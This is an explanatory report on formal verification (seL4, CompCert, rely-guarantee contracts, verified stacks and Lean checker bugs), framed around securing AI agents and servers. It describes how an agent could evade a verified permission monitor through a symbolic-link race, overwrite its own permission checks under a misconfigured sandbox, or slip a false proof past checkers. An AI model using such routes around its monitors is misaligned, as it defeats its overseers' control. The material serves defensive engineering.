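The proofs also found 144 bugs in the C code, on top of 16 that had turned up during student projects and while porting the kernel to another processor. Together, that is about 18 bugs per thousand lines, in code that skilled programmers had written from a very precise specification. Most of the 144 were simple slips. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but one line of the kernel checked for zero.

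### Integrity and confidentiality

The team later proved security properties of seL4, including integrity. They described each system's access rights as a policy, such as "the browser may write to its own memory and send messages to the file server", and proved that whatever a program asks the kernel to do, the kernel changes only what the policy lets that program change. They proved this about the abstract specification, and refinement extended the result to the C code. The integrity proof took 7.4 person-months, about an order of magnitude less than they thought a direct proof about the code would need.

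Confidentiality was harder because refinement doesn't automatically preserve it. In the block-list example, sample may return any member of S. A programmer could write a version that returns the smallest address if a secret bit is 0 and the largest if it is 1. This is a valid refinement, since both addresses are members of S, but it reveals the secret. The seL4 team had to remove the choices visible to user programs from the abstract specification and repair the existing proofs. They also changed the scheduler so that one group of programs could not influence when another group ran. The confidentiality work took about 41 person-months in total.

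The proofs have to be redone for each type of processor. Heiser (2026) expected the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm chips to be finished by mid-2026, and the seL4 Foundation has since announced that it is complete.

### Which attacks remain?

A proof like seL4's rules out undefined behaviour as well as buffer overflows. Undefined behaviour is the C standard's term for operations, such as reading through a null pointer, after which the program may do anything. Klein and colleagues had to prove that each pointer was valid wherever the kernel used it. The proof also rules out missing checks if the specification requires them. Many of the design bugs that the seL4 proofs exposed were missing checks on data from user programs, and attackers can often exploit such omissions.

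Even if engineers have verified the server that holds an AI model's weights, a thief with a stolen password can log in and download them, because the specification allows the password's owner to do so. Misconfiguration is just as dangerous. If somebody gives an agent's sandbox write access to the program that checks the agent's permissions, seL4 will correctly let the agent overwrite the checks.

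The specification may also be wrong. For example, a server can have two addresses, and if the administrator blocks only one, the agent can reach the server through the other. The block list works as specified, but the specification only covers an address, when the administrator wanted to block the server.

### The price

Klein and colleagues spent about 2.2 person-years developing seL4 and 20 proving it correct. Nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. They estimated that a team that already knew the method would need eight person-years to build and verify a similar new kernel, twice what a standard cost model predicted for seL4 without a proof. People with that knowledge are rare. In the projects that the National Academies reviewed, most of the developers had a doctorate in a field related to verification or were working towards one. All these figures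 come from projects in which people wrote the proofs, and AI systems may lower them.

Verified code can be fast. In the 1970s, a group at UCLA had to simplify its kernel so much for verification that it ran about ten times slower. The seL4 project aimed to be at most 10% slower than the fastest kernels. In 2009, seL4 took 224 processor cycles to send a message, compared with 206 for a rival with hand-written assembly code. The team had not yet verified the code path that achieved this speed. When they did, they found a few defects. Fixing them raised the figure to 259 cycles, and further tuning reduced it to 227. Amazon's Dafny program answers requests three times faster than the one it replaced.

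Programmers give up some freedom. The seL4 kernel was written without several features of C, including calls through function pointers, and was designed to run on a single processor with interrupts mostly switched off.

Changes to verified code can take a lot of work to re-verify, and the size of a change doesn't reliably predict how much. In the seL4 kernel, a new system call that bundled several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Another change, a faster way of replying to messages, affected less than 5% of the code but broke invariants throughout the kernel, and re-verification took about a person-year. New variants of the kernel also need verification. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) includes a new correctness proof for one configuration on 64-bit RISC-V processors, with another under way for Arm, and these two efforts uncovered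 several of the bugs fixed in that release. Developers who want to verify an agent program and keep adding tools to it would need a design in which a new tool doesn't break existing invariants.

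## How do proofs about parts become a proof about a whole system?

When one part of a small kernel like seL4 changes, a single team can redo the affected proofs throughout the kernel. That would be impractical for an AI agent whose tools, sandbox and network services come from different suppliers. The usual solution is an assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component will do if its surroundings meet certain conditions. Engineers verify each component against its own contract, then prove that the contracts fit together without re-examining the code.

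Preconditions, like the Dafny method's requirement that y be positive, are the simplest case. The caller acts before the method does, so the argument can't be circular. But when two components run at the same time, each may depend on the other.

### Two programs that copy each other

Suppose component A has the guarantee a, and component B has the guarantee b. The obvious rule for combining them is:

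```
A satisfies a, assuming b
B satisfies b, assuming a
--------------------------------------
A and B running together satisfy a and b
```

In ordinary logic, this doesn't follow. "If b then a" and "if a then b" are both true when a and b are both false. *A Logical View of Composition* calls the reasoning "obviously (and intriguingly) circular", and yet the rule often gives the right answer. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, showed when it works by using two tiny programs:

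```
A:  c starts at 0;  repeat forever:  c := d
B:  d starts at 0;  repeat forever:  d := c
```

Let a be "c is always 0" and b be "d is always 0". A satisfies a as long as d stays at 0, and B satisfies b as long as c does. The rule lets us conclude, correctly, that both variables stay at 0.

Now let a be "c eventually becomes 1" and b be "d eventually becomes 1". If d becomes 1, A will copy it, and if c becomes 1, B will copy it. Both programs still meet their contracts, but this time the conclusion is false, because they copy zeros to each other forever.

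"Always 0" is a safety property, which means that any violation happens at a definite moment. For the first conclusion to fail, one of the programs would have to be the first to change its variable, breaking its guarantee while its assumption still held, which its contract forbids. A violation of "eventually 1" doesn't happen at a definite moment, because at every step the variable might still become 1 later, so neither program is ever the first to fail.

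Abadi and Lamport built this argument into the contract. Their first version was "if the assumption E holds, then the guarantee M holds". As Lamport explains in his note on the paper, this allows a component to violate M first if its environment violates E later. The improved contract requires the component to satisfy M up to step n + 1 if the environment satisfies E up to step n.

With contracts of this kind, they could prove a sound rule for any number of components. Restricted to safety properties and slightly simplified, it is:

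```
If    E and M1, ..., Mn together imply each assumption E1, ..., En,
and   E and M1, ..., Mn together imply M,
then  the n components together satisfy M, assuming E.
```

E is what the whole system assumes about the outside world, M is what it guarantees, and Ei and Mi are the assumption and guarantee of component i. Suppose E and all the components' guarantees have held up to step n. The first condition implies that all the components' assumptions have also held up to step n. Each component's contract then implies that its guarantee holds up to step n + 1, and the argument repeats from there. Both conditions concern only contracts, so the proof remains valid if a supplier rewrites a component, as long as the new code meets the old contract.

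Engineers who need an "eventually" guarantee have to break the circle, for instance by showing that A sets c to 1 without waiting for B. Maier proved in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that any rule like this either allows false conclusions or misses some true ones. Engineers using a sound rule will therefore sometimes have to reason about several components together.

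Abadi and Lamport admitted that they had applied their theorem for combining ready-made components only to toy examples. Lamport grew more sceptical and later subtitled his paper *Composition* "A Way to Make Proofs Harder". If one team writes all the parts of a system, reasoning about the whole may well be easier than combining proofs about the parts. But a supplier who doesn't know where a component will be used has to state what the component assumes, and most of an agent's tools come from such suppliers.

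### Programs that share memory

Programs that share memory can interfere with each other between any two steps. To handle this interference, Cliff Jones's *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983) proposed adding two conditions to a program's usual precondition and postcondition. A rely condition limits how other programs may change the shared memory, and a guarantee condition limits how the program itself may change it. Both relate the memory before a change to the memory after it.

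In the notation that Höfner (2023), in *Rely-Guarantee*, teaches, {P, R} c {G, Q} means that program c, started in a state that satisfies P and subject only to changes that R allows, makes only changes that G allows and satisfies Q if it finishes. The rule for running two programs in parallel is:

```
{P1, R or G2} c1 {G1, Q1}      {P2, R or G1} c2 {G2, Q2}
---------------------------------------------------------
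{P1 and P2, R} c1 || c2 {G1 or G2, Q1 and Q2}
```

Each program must tolerate the changes that the outside world (R) and its partner (G1 or G2) may make. The rule is circular in the same way as Abadi and Lamport's, and both are sound because a step that breaks a guarantee condition does so at a definite moment.

One of Jones's examples is a search for the first element of an array that has some property p. Several tasks each search some of the positions. A shared variable t holds the lowest successful position so far, and a task can skip any position above t. The contract for each task is roughly:

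```
rely:       this task's part of the array does not change; t never rises
guarantee:  every change to t lowers it, to a position
            whose element has property p
```

The tasks can read the array but not change it, so each task's guarantee implies what the others rely on. If t could rise, the search might fail. For example, a task that skipped position 7 because t was 5 would have missed the answer if t later rose to 9.

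The obvious code breaks the guarantee. Suppose t is 9 and one task has found that position 5 qualifies. It reads t and finds that 5 is lower, but before it writes 5, another task writes 3. The first task then writes 5, which raises t from 3 to 5. Jones's solution was to have a separate task manage t, comparing and storing in a single action.

An earlier method, by Susan Owicki and David Gries, verified the finished programs separately and then checked that no step of one invalidated the proof of the other. Jones objected that developers might discover a bad assumption only after building on it. With his rely and guarantee conditions, developers can check that the contracts match before anybody writes the code. His method didn't yet deal with deadlock, in which programs wait for each other forever.

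### A permission check that comes too early

An agent's permission check can go wrong in the same way as the obvious code for t. Suppose an agent may read files only in the folder /work. A monitor approves or refuses each path, and a file store opens the files. Engineers have proved both correct:

```
monitor:  if it approves path p in state s1,
          then target(p, s1) is inside /work
store:    given path p in state s2, it opens target(p, s2)
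```

Here, target(p, s) is the file that path p leads to when the file system is in state s. The agent now does the following:

1. It asks to read /work/report.txt.
2. The monitor follows the path, finds an ordinary file inside /work, and approves the request.
3. A program that the agent started earlier replaces report.txt with a symbolic link, a name that redirects to another file. This one leads to /secrets/key.
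4. The store opens /work/report.txt, follows the link and returns the key.

The monitor and the store both met their specifications, but the monitor's theorem is about state s1, the store's is about state s2, and neither connects the two. Security engineers call this gap a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Rerunning either component's proof or testing the components separately would not reveal it.

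Hayes, Jones and Meincke (2024) discuss a small version of the problem. A program tests whether v ≤ w and then runs code that needs this to be true, while other programs can change both variables. They repair it with a rely condition that v never rises and w never falls. The equivalent condition for files is:

```
rely:  for every step by another program, from state s to state s',
       if target(p, s) is inside /work, then so is target(p, s')
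```

If the target is inside /work when the monitor checks it, this condition keeps it there until the store opens it. The two theorems then combine into the one the engineers wanted.

But another component has to guarantee the condition, in this case the sandbox. It must stop the agent's programs from creating links that lead out of /work. Blocking new links isn't quite enough, because an administrator may have left such a link in the folder, and a program could rename it to report.txt. An engineer would discover this case when trying to prove the guarantee.

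A better repair is to change the interface so that the monitor checks the opened file and not its name:

```
open(p):   returns a handle h for the file that p leads to now,
           and records the file's location as place(h);
           neither the file nor place(h) changes for this h
check(h):  approves h only if place(h) is inside /work
read(h):   requires that the monitor has approved h;
           returns the contents of the file that h stands for
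```

Replacing report.txt after open has no effect on h. If the agent replaces report.txt before open, place(h) is in /secrets and the monitor refuses. So every file the agent reads was inside /work when the store opened it, whatever the agent's programs did to the folder. Both repairs concern only where files are, so if someone gives the secret file a second name inside /work (a "hard link"), the monitor may correctly approve it.

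In *Toward Total-System Trustworthiness* (2022), a column for *Communications of the ACM*, Peter Neumann argues that many system failures arise in the interactions between components. He calls the required properties of a whole system "emergent" because engineers often can't derive them from the properties of its components alone. In the file example, engineers could derive the system's required property only after stating an assumption that neither component's specification mentioned.

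### Why secrets are harder to protect

The rule about /work can be checked one run at a time, by seeing whether the agent read a forbidden file in that run. Checking confidentiality means comparing runs that differ only in the secret. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* explains that Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the name "hyperproperty" for requirements on a whole set of runs.

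This is why refinement can destroy confidentiality, as it did with the block list's sample operation. Refinement only removes behaviours, so it can't add a harmful run. But confidentiality can depend on the runs it removes, because an output reveals nothing about the secret as long as the program could have produced it for either value.

Joining two secure components can have the same effect. Suppose A receives secret messages from a user and exchanges private messages with other components, sending an unpredictable number of them. When the day ends, A publishes whether the total number of messages it sent and received was odd or even. This reveals nothing about the user, because A's own messages could have made the total odd or even however many the user sent. B works the same way but has no user.

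Now connect them so that A's private messages go to B and B's go to A, and let x be the number of messages that pass between them and u the number from the user:

```
A publishes whether x + u is odd or even
B publishes whether x     is odd or even
```

If the two answers match, u is even, and otherwise it is odd. Anyone who reads both answers therefore learns something about the user's secret messages. Each component relied on unpredictable messages to mask its answer, but once connected, they use the same mask, so the observer can cancel it out.

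The two-way connection is essential because if B sent its messages elsewhere, they would still mask its answer, and comparing the two answers would reveal nothing. Daryl McCullough had conjectured that non-interference, a standard formal version of confidentiality, still holds when engineers join components without feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved this and also showed how to connect components with feedback while preserving non-interference.

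The other option is to require a stronger property of every part. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness, which limits what a user can infer about secret information. A system built by connecting restrictive components is itself restrictive. In an inference server, the scheduler, cache and other parts handle many users' text and constantly exchange messages. Proving that no part leaks secrets on its own would not prove the same of the whole server. Its engineers would need to prove a property like restrictiveness for every part, or write a separate proof for the assembled server.

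### From the program down to the circuit

The monitor and the file store work side by side. Components can also sit on top of each other, with an application running on machine code that a compiler produced, and the machine code running on a processor. A proof for each layer uses the specification of the layer below:

```
1. Under the rules of the programming language,
   the application meets its specification.
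2. Under the rules of the instruction set,
   the compiled program behaves as the application does.
3. Under the rules of the hardware language,
   the processor's circuit follows the rules of the instruction set.
-------------------------------------------------------------------
Under the rules of the hardware language,
the circuit running the compiled program meets the specification.
```

The rules of the programming language and the instruction set appear above the line but not below it. Adam Chlipala of MIT points this out in *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*. A formal definition of a programming language can be as long as a book, and an error in it could ruin a proof that stops at that definition. If engineers verify the layers on both sides and join the proofs, nobody has to trust or even read the definition. Only the specification at the top, the hardware model at the bottom,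 and the proof checker remain in the trusted computing base.

Errors in a middle specification can no longer make the final theorem false. If the specification guarantees more than the code does, the proof of the layer below fails. If it guarantees too little, the proof of the layer above fails. An error that gets past both proofs has no effect on the final theorem.

Chlipala's example is a program that reads the 101st element of a 100-element sequence. In C, this is undefined behaviour, so the compiler may even delete safety checks that come after the read. Suppose the application's developers used a definition of C in which the read returns a harmless default value, while the compiler's developers used the standard one. Both teams could complete their proofs, yet the combined system could still fail. If they had to use the same definition, one team would be unable to complete its proof.

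This is why extending a proof to more of a system can reduce what people have to trust, which is unusual in security engineering. As Chlipala notes, the benefit extends only to what the final theorem covers. If a stack's theorem doesn't cover timing, a middle layer could leak secrets through timing even though every proof is valid.

Lööw (2019) similarly argues in *Building Verified Hardware and Verified Stacks in HOL* that a complete proof for a program that prints "hello world" shows that the instruction set's specification is realistic enough to implement and detailed enough to use. But Lööw cautions that the program may use only a few instructions, so someone who wants to reuse the specification for another program can't assume that the rest of it is equally good.

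### Whole-stack proofs so far

Few teams have completed such a proof. Computational Logic, a company in Texas, published an early one in 1989. The table compares it with three later systems.

| System | What the proof joins | What it runs | Where the proof stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational Logic stack (1989) | Compiler, assembler and processor | Small programs in a Pascal-like language | Logic gates |
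| CakeML on Silver (2019) | Program, compiler, system calls and processor | Programs in CakeML, including its own compiler and a proof checker | Verilog, a language for describing circuits |
| Light bulb (2021) | Application, device drivers, compiler and processor | One program that switches a lamp on and off over a network | A hardware description language |
| Garage door (2024) | Application, cryptography and compiler | One program that opens a door for the holder of a private key | The processor's instruction set |

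CakeML is a programming language with a verified compiler, and Silver is a simple processor that Lööw designed and verified for it. If a CakeML program has a proof of correctness, the proof carries over to the compiled program running on Silver. Lööw and his colleagues loaded the processor onto an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, and ran the CakeML compiler on it.

Lööw compared the result with J Moore's challenge to build a practical computing system verified "from transistors to software". The stack has the mathematical warranty that Moore wanted, and anyone can download the proof checker and the proofs. But the proofs don't reach the transistors, because an unverified commercial tool turns the Verilog description into a configuration for the FPGA. The stack also fails Moore's requirement that people outside formal methods should find the system useful. Silver is too slow for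 industry, partly because it isn't pipelined, meaning it doesn't overlap the execution of instructions. Lööw points out that someone could verify a pipelined processor against the same instruction set and swap it in without redoing the proofs about software, the same advantage that contracts give to components working side by side.

Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, aimed for something closer to a real product than earlier projects, which they criticised for using invented instruction sets and unrealistic input and output. Their light-bulb controller uses the RISC-V instruction set, which commercial chips also use, and receives its commands over a network. They verified all the digital parts of the system together in one proof assistant, Rocq. The proof for the 2024 garage-door opener did not cover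 the processor, but its software does something harder, running a cryptographic protocol so that only the owner can open the door. It was demonstrated on a Lego garage with a microcontroller on the roof.

These proofs are impressive, but the computers they cover are very small. All four systems run simple software on a single processor, and the last three have no operating system. Verisoft, a German project that Lööw also mentions, went further by building a system for writing, signing and sending email, in which several programs communicate on verified hardware.

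An AI server typically runs Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code, compared with 8,700 in seL4. It also needs drivers for its AI chips, compilers for the programs that run on them, and inference software that serves many users at once. A current AI chip can have more than 200 billion transistors. Besides the system's size, developers would have to deal with thousands of operations that run in parallel and share memory, which would require rely conditions everywhere. The server must also keep users' data apart, which brings in the difficulties of proving confidentiality. Neumann considers proofs that span hardware to applications a long-term goal even for new systems, and mostly out of reach for existing ones.

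The light bulb and the garage door are better examples of what is possible now. A team could plausibly verify all of a device that size, and such a device could hold a cryptographic key or control a single switch in a data centre.

### Proofs that don't fit together

Proofs about parts built by different teams, such as a kernel, a compiler and an encryption library, rarely fit together into a proof about the whole stack. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* attributes this to what it calls "Formal Babel". Researchers have written dozens of incompatible formal definitions of C, and their models of memory and of programs running in parallel are similarly duplicated. Each group has also developed its own proof methods and trusted tools.

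A theorem that a C program is correct relies on a particular definition of C. To combine it with a theorem about a compiler that uses another definition, somebody has to prove that the two definitions agree on everything the program does. If the theorems are in different proof assistants, as with seL4's in Isabelle and the CompCert C compiler's in Rocq, somebody must first translate one of the definitions, and a mistake in the translation could make the combined argument invalid.

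Proofs connect when the people writing them plan for it. Galois gives the example of VST, a tool for verifying C programs. VST uses CompCert's definition of C, so a proof in VST applies to the machine code that CompCert produces. Lööw's team did everything in one proof assistant, HOL4. He argues that this is less restrictive than it sounds, because outside tools can still find proofs for HOL4 to check. His team used a solver this way for some complicated facts about binary arithmetic.

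Galois wants each major language to have one shared formal definition covering the features production software uses. It also wants verified compilers that perform as well as today's unverified ones, and verification tools with common foundations. The company works in this field and would benefit from the investment, but its diagnosis fits the record, since the successful stacks all came from teams that designed their layers to fit together. Galois also expects AI to make proofs abundant. If AI systems write those proofs against dozens of different definitions of C, there will be many more verified components but still no easy way to combine them.

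## What do the proofs assume about compilers, proof checkers and surrounding code?

A proof that connects an application, a compiler and a processor can still depend on unverified software. In 2009, Klein and colleagues assumed that seL4's compiler, assembly code and boot code were correct. seL4's developers now publish a list of assumptions that shows which of these remain.

| Software | What it does | Status now |
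|---|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | Turn the C code into a binary | On some processors, a tool checks their output |
| Assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm | Enters and leaves the kernel, and operates some hardware directly | Still assumed correct |
| Boot code, about 1,200 lines | Puts the kernel into its first state | Still assumed correct, although the team once verified an earlier version against an executable specification |
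| Drivers for devices with direct memory access | Tell those devices which memory to use | Still assumed harmless or absent |

The team reviews the assembly and boot code by hand. If the boot code leaves the kernel in a bad initial state, the rest of the proof depends on a false assumption.

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device such as a network card read and write memory without going through the processor. The kernel keeps programs apart by configuring the processor's memory protection. DMA bypasses that protection, so a faulty driver could make the device overwrite the kernel. seL4's developers say that drivers for such devices must also be verified for the proof to carry over. The confidentiality proof that the team presented at NICTA (2013), an Australian research institute, covered only systems with DMA disabled.

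This is a serious obstacle for AI servers, because AI chips move their data by DMA and have large drivers. Instead of verifying the driver, developers could use an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory a device can reach. The code that configures the IOMMU would then be part of the trusted computing base.

The proof also assumes that the team identified every condition needed to keep the kernel's own memory accesses normal. These accesses go through address translation tables that the kernel itself edits. The team proved that the kernel meets the conditions they identified, but no tool checked that they had found them all, and the developers acknowledge that a person could have made a mistake there.

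### From C code to the binary

In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein removed the compiler from seL4's assumptions without verifying it. They used GCC, an ordinary unverified compiler, and checked what it produced:

1. One tool translates each function in the binary into a graph of simple steps, using a formal model of the Arm instruction set.
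2. Another tool translates the C version of the function into the same kind of graph, using the definition of C from the kernel proof.
3. Automatic solvers try to prove that the first graph refines the second.

The method worked for every function in the original proof at GCC's first optimisation level, and for most at the second. Because refinements chain together, the theorem about the C code then also applies to the binary.

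As in proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust the producer, here the compiler. The check has to run again for each new binary, and it can fail on correct code if the solvers can't verify an optimisation. seL4's developers therefore specify which compiler settings to use. They also say that the two solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, offer less assurance than the proof assistants used for the rest of the proof. However, a solver bug would do harm here only if it made the check miss a compiler bug in the same function.

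### CompCert's theorem

The other approach is to verify the compiler once, for all programs. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France did this with CompCert, a C compiler whose proof is in Rocq. Its main theorem is, in simplified form:

```
for every C program S:
  if CompCert compiles S to machine-level code T,
  and S never runs into undefined behaviour,
  then behaviours(T) ⊆ behaviours(S)
```

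A behaviour is the sequence of the program's inputs and outputs, together with whether it finishes. The last line restates the refinement relation. The compiler may pick any order of evaluation that C allows, and may remove or rearrange calculations, provided that the compiled program has only behaviours that the source program allows.

CompCert's theorem applies only when the compiler accepts the source program and that program has no undefined behaviour. A version of CompCert that rejected every program would therefore satisfy the theorem. If a program reads past the end of an array, which is undefined behaviour, the theorem gives no guarantee. Anyone relying on CompCert must first show that the source program has no undefined behaviour, as the seL4 proof does for the kernel.

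*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 30 verified systems in use. It puts CompCert at 135,000 lines and six person-years of work, and notes that only a few compilers have a proof like CompCert's. Most verified programs therefore go through an unverified compiler, usually without a check like the one for seL4.

### Testing compilers with random programs

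Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr measured how much difference CompCert's proof makes in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. Each one avoids undefined behaviour and ends by printing a checksum of its variables, so it has only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If two differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and they took the majority's answer as correct.

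In three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two most widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert also had faults, but in different places. Errors in its front end, which reads the C text and which nobody had verified at the time, made it produce wrong code. Two other faults came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. The model didn't limit a number that has to fit into a 16-bit field of an instruction, so CompCert could generate an instruction that doesn't exist. The assembler, which turns CompCert's output into binary, rejected it.

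Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's optimisation passes, where the other compilers had many of their worst bugs. Once CompCert's developers had fixed the front end, Csmith ran for about six processor-years without finding another case of wrong code. seL4's developers cite this study as practical evidence of what proofs achieve. It is strong evidence, since the testers had no stake in CompCert and tested its competitors the same way. The study is limited, however, because Csmith's programs left out parts of C, such as floating-point numbers and dynamic memory allocation.

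Ordinary compilers still have plenty of these bugs. In May 2026, the compiler engineer Justin Lebar spent more than $10,000 in one afternoon running AI agents over compiler code. *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit* (Lebar, 2026) reports that the agents found hundreds of plausible bugs in LLVM, not all of them confirmed, and that many made the compiler produce wrong code. Attackers can pay for the same kind of search. A few days after his own search, Lebar estimated that a newer model could find serious bugs at about a fifth of the cost, with a very large margin of error.

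### Three verified distributed systems

A verified program usually relies on unverified code to read files, receive packets and call the operating system. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang, Xi Wang and Arvind Krishnamurthy, reviewed and tested three research systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, looking for faults at the boundary between verified and unverified code. In each system, several machines cooperate, for example to keep copies of the same data.

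"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs across three such systems. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified core to the network and the disk. In Verdi, a server that crashed while saving its state could lose data. In Chapar, a duplicated network packet could break the consistency the proof was meant to guarantee, because the proof assumed that the layer below would handle duplicates. The other five bugs were in the specifications and the verification tools. One tool could treat a crash of the prover as a successful proof.

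Fonseca and his colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves, the part of a distributed system that is notoriously easy to get wrong. The proofs worked, and the bugs were in a small amount of code around them, so testing is more efficient because testers know where to look. The team built a toolkit for testing the boundaries between the verified code and the code around it, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

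An agent program has a large shim layer, which turns the model's text into a request, passes the request to the permission check and carries it out. If an unverified parser in this layer reads a file path differently from the program that later opens the file, the agent will get a different file from the one the verified permission check approved.

### A compression library that AI agents verified

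In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any input below one gigabyte. (Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem.)

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes an attempt to break it. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent doing the testing wouldn't know that the code was verified and give up early. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that bombard software with mutated inputs, for about 19 hours. In 105 million runs, they found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. They did find two other faults:

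- **The archive parser:** This part reads the headers of ZIP files. It believed whatever size a header claimed, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory and crash. No theorem covered the parser.
- **The Lean runtime:** This is the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. A calculation of how much memory to reserve could overflow, after which the program wrote beyond the reserved area. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

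The clean result for lean-zip's own code is better evidence for Lean as a programming language than for the theorems, because Lean manages memory itself and even a Lean program without proofs would avoid most of the memory errors common in C. The runtime fault is the more worrying of the two faults because it affected both verified and unverified programs.

Some developers avoid part of this risk by not using Lean's compiler to build the final product. Lean's developers give the example of SampCert, a verified library that generates random noise to protect privacy in data analysis. Amazon Web Services uses it in a commercial service. A custom tool extracts the deployed code from the Lean version, so users must trust that tool instead of the compiler.

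### Flaws in the eBPF verifier, the Rust compiler and Caliptra

Some unverified programs check other programs, and a flaw in one affects everything it approves. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) reports a search for logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule that its developers expected it to follow but often never wrote down. These bugs may not cause a crash, so fuzzers tend to miss them.

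According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, AI models found problems in three programs of this kind:

- **The Linux eBPF verifier:** The search turned up more than 100 bugs. Maintainers had patched the one that Anthropic described in detail.
- **The Rust compiler:** It had several dozen faults in its type checking. Because of one of them, the compiler could accept a program written entirely in "safe" Rust that used memory after freeing it. A patch was still in progress when the study came out.
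- **Caliptra:** This is a root of trust, the part of a chip that checks the other firmware before letting it run. A flaw in its update process could let it run firmware that it had not checked. Maintainers had fixed this one.

None of these flaws makes a published theorem false. But tools such as Verus rely partly on the Rust compiler's checks, so a program could pass both the tool's checks and the compiler's and still misuse memory. The Caliptra flaw is worse in one way, because an attacker who can replace the firmware doesn't need to find a bug in the verified software above it.

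The study also included a test on 21 publicly known bugs. Without being told what rule each bug broke, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them by reviewing the code and eight by attempting informal proofs of correctness. When given the rule, it found 20 by review and all 21 by informal proof. Some of the newer models in the study could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code, so memory may have inflated the scores. But memory would have helped with or without the rule, so it doesn't explain the gap. Writing down what the software must do seems to make bugs much easier to find, even without a formal proof.

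### What makes a checker accept a proof

Every proof also depends on the software that checks it. In Isabelle, only a small core of code, which implements the basic rules of logic, can create a theorem, and this limits the damage that bugs in other code can do. Lean has a small built-in checker that works by checking types, as Necula and Lee's did. Dafny has no such core and relies on its solver's answers. Lean's developers, who have a competing product, call Dafny's trusted computing base "vast".

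A checker must be right every time, because one false theorem is enough to prove anything. Suppose it accepts a proof that 0 = 1. Then for any memory address x:

```
x = x · 1 = x · 0 = 0
```

Every address therefore equals 0, and so equals every other address. If one address is readable, they all are, so the packet filter has a "valid" safety proof even with its bounds test deleted.

A proof checker can accept a false theorem even if it has no bugs. A proof may use axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and whoever writes the proof can add a false one. Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, and any others on the list deserve a closer look.

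Some proofs involve long calculations, which Lean's built-in checker does slowly. A feature called native_decide instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and adds an extra axiom that the result is right. The checker never repeats the calculation, so the compiler and the runtime become part of the trusted computing base.

In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports finding a text-handling function in Lean whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. Lean could use one to prove that a certain piece of text was empty and the other to prove that it wasn't. The company used this contradiction to produce a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

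The trick was visible in the list of axioms, so a careful receiver would have refused the proof. In a discussion among Lean's developers, Böving and Morrison (2025) explained that Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, bans native_decide in its proofs. Böving still considered native_decide reasonable for people who want a fast calculation and aren't trying to cheat.

### Two checkers fooled at once

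A fault in the built-in checker is harder to notice, because the list of axioms looks normal. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's checker and nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, both accepted it and reported no suspicious axioms.

Brossard (2026) concluded in a security advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, that rechecking with a second program had not been enough against this flaw. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes a more reassuring account from the developers, who say the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's checker failed to examine one part of certain definitions. nanoda did examine that part, but an older version had a different bug that let through an expression in Kumar's proof. nanoda's developers had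 fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report, and Lean's release notes for 28 July 2026 include advice to update nanoda as well for people who may face malicious proofs.

So the second checker would have worked if it had been up to date. But a third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developers had ported that part of the code from Lean's checker. Lean's developers later fixed another bug that was also in nanoda, though they believe lean4lean didn't have it, according to their notes on that release. Checkers written in different programming languages can share a mistake if one team learned from the other's code or if both misunderstood the same rule.

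In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* defends relying on Lean because a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in another. That is broadly right, but the events of the summer show that this protection depends on which checkers, and which versions of them, people run.

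### When an AI system searches for the proof

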